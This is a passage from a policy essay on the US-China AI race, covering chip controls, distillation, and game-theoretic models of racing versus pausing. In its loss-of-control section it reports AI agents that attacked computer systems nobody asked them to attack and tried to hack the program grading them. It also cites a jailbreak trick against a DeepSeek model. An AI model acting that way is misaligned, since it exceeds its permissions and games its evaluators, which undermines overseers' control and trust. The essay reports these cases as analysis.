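A different objection is that Chinese developers make better use of the compute they have. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis that links their focus on efficiency to American chip controls. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model at a time. Epoch AI doubts that greater efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and they made several of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. They can also copy Chinese methods, especially published ones, which would keep those methods from narrowing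 the gap.

Heavy copying may even hold Chinese companies back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he also argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. If an American slowdown or a crackdown on distillation forced other Chinese companies to do more original research, they would probably progress more slowly at first but might later be harder to stay ahead of.

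### Chip controls and the question of self-reliance

The United States can also protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Washington has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022 and of the fast memory they need since December 2024. In January 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, but Beijing, to protect its own chip industry, told Chinese companies to hold off buying it.

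Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the American government may have allowed this on purpose, because it let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved business for American cloud companies and let it threaten to cut off access later. A new rule that took effect on November 19 covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already do this need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

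There are early signs of an effect. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has admitted that training of its models will slow down. Companies sometimes miss deadlines for other reasons, and a few weeks of evidence can't show how strictly Washington will apply the rule.

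IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By the logarithmic rule, losing the rented compute would set China back about 1.3 months before accounting for drafting. Losing both would set it back about 2.8 months, almost as much as the United States would lose by halving its own compute. Smuggled chips already in China would keep running, so tighter enforcement would take effect gradually. But it can work. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

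Anthropic claims that closing the gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation. The upper end requires China to fall further behind in compute as well. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view. He says his company has lost its Chinese market because of controls, and he wants Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He too has an obvious interest, but the worry that controls encourage China to build its own chips is reasonable. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. David Sacks, who said that every month of the lead counts, also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he worked at the White House. Someone could hold both positions by arguing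 that Chinese dependence on American chips is worth more than a few months of lead, but then each month matters less than Sacks suggested.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chip factories years before the controls began. Beijing has also refused the H200, an American chip it could have had, which suggests that it wants self-reliance with or without the controls. Controls may still make Chinese companies more willing to support that goal. For now, those companies have few good substitutes for American chips. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith reports that IFP expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

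RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that chip controls raise costs but are not an absolute barrier, and that they affect the whole industry more than any single training run. This helps explain how China can produce an excellent model and still be short of chips. In mid-2026, CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* judged that China was becoming more reliant on American technology just to stay six to eight months behind.

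The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different periods. Controls can slow China over the next few years and still leave it more self-sufficient in ten. Analysts quoted by Lin think Huawei may partly fill the gap by 2027, though they expect Chinese models to fall further behind first. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years. If this is right, a slowdown in 2027 would put less of the American lead at risk than the same slowdown in the 2030s, when China may have enough chips of its own.

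## Why it might matter which country leads

A lead of a few months is worth protecting only if something important depends on it. American officials tend to describe the stakes as survival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that American defences would not matter, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said five days later that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat", according to an Associated Press report published by the Miami television station WSVN.

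None of these remarks explains how a lead in software would decide a country's fate. The fullest explanation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's *2028* paper and Amodei's essays make a similar case in more measured language. In its strongest form, the leadership premise is that the first government to control very advanced AI could gain so much power that other countries might never recover, and that of the two countries able to get there first, only the United States has a government that voters and courts can restrain.

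Most of this argument concerns superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and it would be much less convincing about today's chatbots. But its defenders think superintelligence will arrive soon. In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.

Many of the people making the case stand to profit from it. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese companies that charge far less. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China*, an opinion column, argues that American fears of China are mixed with worries about whether AI investors will get their money back, though it also says the fears are real. Officials have motives too, and Bloomberg suggests that Bessent was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. These motives don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason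 to check each step between a better model and a benefit to the public.

### How a better model would win a war

In the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner notes, the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country one to three years ahead could be as dominant as the coalition was. He thinks that country could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were used, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any that remained.

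The comparison works better for a lead of years than for a lead of months. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about what the coalition had, but a six-month lead equals only five. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress were 40 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner says "mere months could be decisive", but only if AI improves so fast that those months separate a roughly human-level system from a far superhuman one.

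A country that leads in AI also has to turn designs into weapons. Bauschard points out that to field AI-driven drones, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to where the fighting is, and a higher model score does none of this. He would ask whether any supposed lead works outside tests, whether the other side has countermeasures and whether the lead will survive the next model release. The Gulf War supports his point, since the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. If China could copy an American design within six months, its larger manufacturing industry might let it field the weapon first.

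Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate the factories. It may, but building them would take years, and the United States would need to stay ahead throughout. Cyberattacks are a better example for defenders of this argument, because they require hardly any factories. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new AI capability in hacking, targeting or controlling drone swarms "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own.

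After building the model, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months therefore let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and fixing a browser doesn't show that a short lead could disable an army. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a short lead bringing a security benefit.

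Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people overestimate the gains from winning, and question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. A nuclear-armed loser needs only a few surviving weapons to make an attack on it disastrous for the winner, who would have to rely on defences that nobody had tried in war. Supporters of American leadership can reply that a country may gain a great deal without complete domination. A rival that can't tell which of its own weapons still work may give way in a crisis, although it might also attack before the gap widens. The military case for leading is therefore reasonable, but on present evidence a six-month lead is much more likely to bring an advantage in hacking than the power to dictate to China.

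### Setting the rules

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules for using it everywhere. This could happen if other countries buy American AI and accept the standards that come with it, or if the United States uses its lead to bargain for rules it wants.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", relies mainly on exports. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The accompanying website announces a race for "global dominance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025).

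But the country with the best model may not have the largest ecosystem. An opinion article in The Daily Wire says that the real Chinese threat is a flood of "good enough" AI, because a model with 80 per cent of the capability at 20 per cent of the price will win more customers than a slightly better one at full price. Anthropic describes a similar danger in its pessimistic scenario for 2028, in which Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China adopts them faster and sells cheap data centres and models to much of the world. A lead of a few months would not prevent this, but lower prices and models that customers can run themselves might.

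Bargaining depends more directly on the lead. In June 2026 Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, the South China Morning Post reported. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was certain and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses. He says the United States did this with nuclear technology, and that no other path has been shown to work.

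The nuclear history supports his argument less than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union helped draft the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons after it had built a large arsenal. A government that is far behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it behind.

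Chinese commentators already talk like this about AI. Victor Gao, of the Centre for China and Globalisation, says China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Defenders can fairly reply that China agreed to government talks on AI in May 2026 while it was behind, but that doesn't show that it agreed because it was behind, or that a larger American lead would make it concede more.

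### Economic gain, and whether inventing first is enough

The economic argument is that the leading country's companies sell the best products and invest the profits, while its other industries become more productive sooner. Aschenbrenner expects growth to reach tens of per cent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than its rival's within a decade at most.

If one country starts growing faster before another, its lead stops widening in percentage terms once both grow at the same rate. Suppose two economies are the same size. One starts growing by 30 per cent a year, and the other stands still for six months before doing the same. The leader will be about 14 per cent larger when the follower starts, and still 14 per cent larger ten years later. With a two-year delay, it would be 69 per cent larger. These are valuable advantages, but for the percentage lead to keep widening,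 the follower must be unable to get the same technology, or the leader must keep finding ways to grow faster.

The economist Jason Furman objects to the idea of a race because there is no finish line. Anthropic concedes this, and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" in which intelligence is only one of four fronts. The others are adoption at home, sales abroad, and staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. If there is no finish line, a country that is overtaken for a few months may be able to recover, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's "no day after tomorrow".

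Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country gains economic power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it throughout its economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. Ding attributes such differences partly to education that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

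If AI follows this pattern, a country could fall behind at the frontier for a time and still gain more from AI than its rival. A defender might say that AI will spread much faster than machine tools did, because a company can start using a new model over the internet the day it comes out, and a sufficiently capable model could help reorganise the company. Anthropic still ranks intelligence as the most important front because better models attract more users. These points have some merit, but hospitals must still change their procedures and factories must still change their equipment, which usually takes far longer than six months.

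Ding's cases are weaker evidence about war, because they concern economic power over decades, while a government could use a new hacking tool within weeks. Someone who accepts his account of prosperity can still worry about a Chinese lead, but their argument should be about security, because a temporary Chinese lead in models would not by itself make Americans poor.

### Political freedom

Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Aschenbrenner gives a better reason that doesn't require Americans to be good. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a free society can discover its mistakes and correct them. A dictator who controlled superintelligence might make his mistakes permanent.

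Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner fears that perfectly obedient robots and AI surveillance would replace these people and remove the possibility of a coup or uprising. Anthropic makes the same point about human enforcers and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the tools that worry Amodei most: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

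An American lead seems less likely to protect people who already live under the Chinese government. A state can usually monitor its citizens with a model six months behind the frontier. Chip controls might limit how much surveillance China can carry out, but they would do so whether or not American models were ahead. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would even include a promise to the Chinese government that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

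The lead could do more for people elsewhere. It might deter an attack on Taiwan, or give other governments an alternative to Chinese surveillance systems. Amodei also wants democracies to use superior AI to offer people in autocracies sources of information their governments can't block. A few months' lead over the censors could be useful there, since each side would be trying to outwit the other. But China would have the same tools half a year later. To protect freedom for longer, democracies would have to use the time to build lasting defences, reach an agreement or keep China from catching up.

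Others doubt that American control would be benign. The Decoder points out that Palantir makes Claude available to parts of the US government, and that the immigration agency ICE uses Palantir's software to track down migrants. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that existing law is not fully ready for AI as a tool of autocracy, and that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would question. Defenders of American leadership need to show only that the United States would be easier to stop than a rival if it used AI badly. This is plausible as long as elections, courts and a free press keep working, so their case depends partly on whether AI undermines those institutions.

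### Spending a lead on safety

Several defenders say that leading is what allows a country to be safe, although safety has so far appeared in the argument as something a country gives up in order to lead. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would prevent both from pushing on, because it would be rational for each of them. Aschenbrenner says that the leader may need to delay for six months at a critical moment, or give a large share of its compute to safety research. A two-year lead would leave room for that, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

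Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found that when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards. These differences are serious, but they mostly concern people misusing AI. They are weaker evidence about which country's developers would keep control of a superintelligence, which nobody has yet had to do.

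The benefit also depends on whether the leader is willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. Trump has said that winning would help to address the risks. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Speaker of the House Mike Johnson says that "safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits", and that safety methods improve as innovation continues. Many safety methods do improve this way, since researchers need capable models to study. But the methods may not be ready in time, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the option of slowing down.

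Johnson has been less open to that option. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports his warning that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development. Anyone who would oppose a slowdown no matter how long the American lead became can't count the chance to slow down as a benefit of that lead. They can still argue that a long lead reduces the pressure to release models early, but competition between American companies would create much of that pressure even if China were years behind.

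The present lead is fairly small for anyone who wants to use it for a delay. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up all of it if China kept advancing at its usual pace, or about half of it on the more optimistic estimate that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. The small lead is a good argument for lengthening it through chip controls and security, but a much weaker argument for faster development, because a company that speeds up to gain time for safety will also need that time sooner.

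### A lead that compounds

Critics have the most trouble with the possibility that AI will build better AI, because most of their objections assume that a follower can catch up after a while and that the leader's advantage will stay modest until then. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI scholars believe that the loser of a race to superintelligence could not catch up with the winner's exponential growth. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

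Exponential growth alone doesn't widen the leader's relative advantage. If AI research doubles in speed every year, a leader six months ahead always works about 1.4 times as fast as its follower. That ratio grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last, for example if the first takes 12 months, the second six, the third three and the fourth a month and a half, and the follower goes through the same stages six months later.

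| Months since the leader began | Leader's research speed | Follower's research speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but those six months come to matter far more. Furman's point about the finish line therefore isn't decisive, because even a contest with no natural end can pass through a period when one side is strong enough to end it. If the leader could use those months to disable its rival's data centres or make its own territory safe from attack, the follower might never catch up.

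Nobody knows whether AI research will accelerate like this. Each doubling may be harder than the last, and automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. Growth has to level off eventually, and when it does, a follower that is still free to develop AI will close the gap. Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner warns that if Chinese spies stole the weights of an automated researcher, China could begin the same process at once and might finish first by taking fewer precautions. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of months will be decisive, but they don't make the chance negligible. Even a one-in-ten chance would matter, because the harm could be permanent.

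### An AI that its leader cannot control

The leadership premise assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to direct it. Bauschard notices that Amodei fears AI escaping human control, yet warns about China as if the state could control the same technology. Amodei says that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But in the same essay, he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

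If the builder loses control of its AI, it matters much less which country the builder was in. Suppose that a Chinese lead would be 100 units worse than an American one if the leader kept control, and that losing control would be equally bad in either country. If each country would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control, the expected harm of China overtaking America falls from 100 units to 60, because in the other 40 per cent of cases it makes no difference which country leads.

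Defenders can reply that the two countries' chances of keeping control aren't equal. If Chinese developers had only a 50 per cent chance, being overtaken would add 80 units of expected harm. If, as in the earlier illustration, slowing down raised the chance of being overtaken from 20 to 50 per cent, going fast would prevent 24 units of expected harm. But if the hurry also cut America's own chance of keeping control from 60 to 50 per cent, it would add 24 units, and the United States would gain nothing by going fast. The figures are invented, but they show why even someone who thinks China would be a worse and more careless leader can't ignore a modest loss of American care.

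The accelerating growth that makes a short lead so valuable also makes AI harder to control. In the table, the leader's research speed quadruples between months 18 and 22.5, so its safety researchers have only a few months to understand systems that are changing ever faster. If the leader stopped for six months to let them catch up, a follower that kept going would draw level. The stronger the case that a few months' lead could be decisive, the less time the leader can take, without risking that lead, to make sure it will control its own AI.

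In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) urged the United States to "out-compete" China commercially and militarily, and to supply allies with American AI before they had to choose the Chinese alternative. But he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the two countries might be able to make a deal on that part of the technology if they could verify each other's compliance.

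## Why rivals take more risk: the race as a game

A leader that pauses development to work on safety endangers its lead only if the follower keeps going, and the follower may keep going only because it doesn't trust the leader to stay paused. The inequality for the comparison premise omits this interaction because it uses a fixed number for the chance of being overtaken. Game theory studies choices in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

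### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the claim that others will build AI if we don't assumes this structure, and disputes that it fits the real race. In the trust game, also called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if he expects the other to join him.

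In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs in the middle column below to express what supporters of racing believe. The last column changes two of those payoffs to make a trust game. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to one country, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to one country, trust game |
|---|---|---|
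| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In the last column, a country still does best by racing if its rival races, but it does best by holding back if its rival holds back.

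The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back, because it could take advantage of the rival's restraint. Promises and inspections therefore achieve nothing without a penalty, such as a threat to start racing too. In the trust game, good evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough. If the rival holds back with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $3p$ for holding back and $2p + (1 - p)$ for racing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

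Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing misjudge the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers, the payoff for racing is still never lower than for holding back, and it is higher if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. Holding back is better only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. They suggest in a footnote that it may be, since human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

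Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same assumptions as supporters of racing and arrive at the trust game. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race threatens the survival of both through war or loss of control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a prisoner's dilemma instead. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always loses. That formula has no term for a disaster, which almost guarantees a prisoner's dilemma. Which game describes the race depends largely on how bad a disaster would be and how likely racing makes it, and most formal models try to include both.

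### How competition cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model on which much of this work is based. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

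A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens $1/n$ of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

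$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It also falls if $\mu$ is small, because then skill makes little difference and cutting corners is the easiest way to get ahead.

The surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu = 2$, worked out from the paper's formulas.

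| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of safety. When everybody knows everything, the best team always wins, but its precautions depend on how close the next team is. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.3 and still win, so it causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. A leader that is far ahead can take every precaution, but this doesn't make up for the risk in close races.

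Knowing rivals' positions as well as their own can lead teams to take less risk when capability ($\mu$) matters little and enmity ($e$) is low. With two teams and $\mu$ and $e$ both at 0.5, disaster follows 78 per cent of the time if teams know only their own position and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. But the risk of disaster in the model is always lowest when teams know no one's position, including their own.

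In 2013 ignorance was a fair description of AI research, because nobody knew which methods would work. Today anyone can look up roughly how far apart the leading models are, so the last column is closer to the truth. But the result doesn't justify secrecy. The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they learn later, so information can't help them catch a cheat. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

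### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so a team that is about to lose has little reason for caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than losing. The paper, a May preprint that has not been peer reviewed, responds to critics who say that every state has an interest in racing to superintelligence even if all would prefer a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the best choice for each depends on five quantities.

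- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far the leading state is ahead, counting its computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1 - W$, so at $W = 1$ the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of catastrophe, $C$, is the harm that uncontrolled superintelligence does to both states, measured against the value of a safe win. A catastrophe pays $-C$.
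- The uncertainty, $\sigma$, is the part played by luck. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.
- The safety level, $s$, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means that a racer who wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time.

The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers and is very uncertain. Racing also makes a state faster. If two equally capable states make different choices, the one that races wins with probability

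$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 0.82. The paper shows its results only in charts, without a worked example, but the formulas in its appendix give the following chances for equal rivals with $W = 1$.

| What the two states do | Chance that a given state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races alone | 69.5% | 12.3% |
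| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |
| Its rival races alone | 18.2% | 12.3% |

Suppose that the rival pauses. By racing, a state gains 19.5 percentage points of safe victory and adds 12.3 points of catastrophe. This is worth doing only if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as costly as a safe win is valuable. Now suppose that the rival races. By pausing, a state gives up 24.3 points of safe victory and removes only 2.74 points of catastrophe, since the rival will probably win and may cause one anyway. Pausing is worth it only if $C$ is above about 8.9. The appendix's general formulas for the two thresholds, with equal rivals, agree:

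$$C_1 = \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right) - 1 \approx 1.59$$

$$C_2 = \frac{sW}{2(1-s)}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma} - 1\right) - 1 \approx 8.86$$

When $C$ is below 1.6, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. At $C = 1$, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, pausing is best even if the rival is certain to race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do what it expects the other to do, as in the trust game.

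How much trust a state needs depends on where $C$ falls between the thresholds. At $C = 2$, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. At $C = 5$, 20 per cent is enough, because two careful states have so much to lose from a race. A government that doubts China's word could still have good reason to pause if it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously enough.

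With $W = 1$, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe $-C$, so $C = 5$ means that the drop from a safe loss to a catastrophe is five times as large as the drop from a safe win to a safe loss. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction, and that people could live on under Chinese dominance, might well put $C$ above 8.9. Someone like Bessent, who says nothing would matter after a Chinese victory, seems to put it close to zero.

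The thresholds also move a good deal when the other assumptions change.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Racing is always best below | Pausing is always best above |
|---|---|---|
| $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | $C = 1.6$ | $C = 8.9$ |
| $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 2.2$ |
| $W = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 5.9$ |

When luck matters more, a racer who cuts corners is less likely to win. In the second row, a lone racer wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 82. A smaller advantage for the winner also reduces the incentive to race, and the size of that advantage depends partly on what the loser expects the winner to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling problem. A state that may gain a decisive advantage knows whether it would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. If the leader could credibly show that it would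 hold back, the follower would have less to fear from losing and less reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, which would move the world towards a pause. Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. None of it measures how bad either government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

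### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. For equal rivals, Preemption occurs below 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9. Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, requires a capability gap.

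With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a range of $C$ in which only the leader pauses appears once the gap reaches about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced, and 62 per cent of the time if it paused and the follower raced. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of a safe victory by 12.6 percentage points, but it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5.7 per cent, so the leader prefers to pause whenever $C$ is above about 1.35. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and the follower prefers to race as long as $C$ is below about 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses even though it knows that the follower won't. Above 3.56, the follower pauses too.

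This case matters most to the American debate because the United States is ahead and many officials expect China to exploit any restraint. In this case they are right about China, but that doesn't mean America should race, because the leader can give up some of its lead to make a catastrophe less likely. If it pauses, however, it is three times as likely to lose as it would be if both raced. An official who fears defeat almost as much as catastrophe would therefore be consistent in refusing to pause.

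Whether the United States has a large enough lead is hard to say, because the model doesn't include time and a gap of 0.2 can't be converted into months. The gap is in the same units as safety, though, and racing gives a state a boost of 0.15, so Subversion requires a lead roughly as large as what the follower can gain by cutting corners. If an American halt of six months would use up about half of a six-month lead, as the estimate based on drafting suggests, the lead might be large enough for a short pause, but it would not be large enough for a long one.

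### Pacing as a game over time

The states in this model choose once between racing and pausing, but most proposals for pacing involve something in between. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, models two companies that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the more advanced company's AI. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk tends to grow as capabilities get further ahead of safety research.

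A company's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both race, each company's profit grows by $\alpha - \beta$ a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, $g$, each company's profit grows by only $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but without the risk.

Let $r$ be the yearly rate at which companies discount future profits and $\lambda$ the yearly risk of disaster during a race. Fudenberg and Koh let this risk change over time, and define an effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing equally valuable. For two companies level with each other at the safety boundary, the values of pacing and racing are

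$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha - \beta)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

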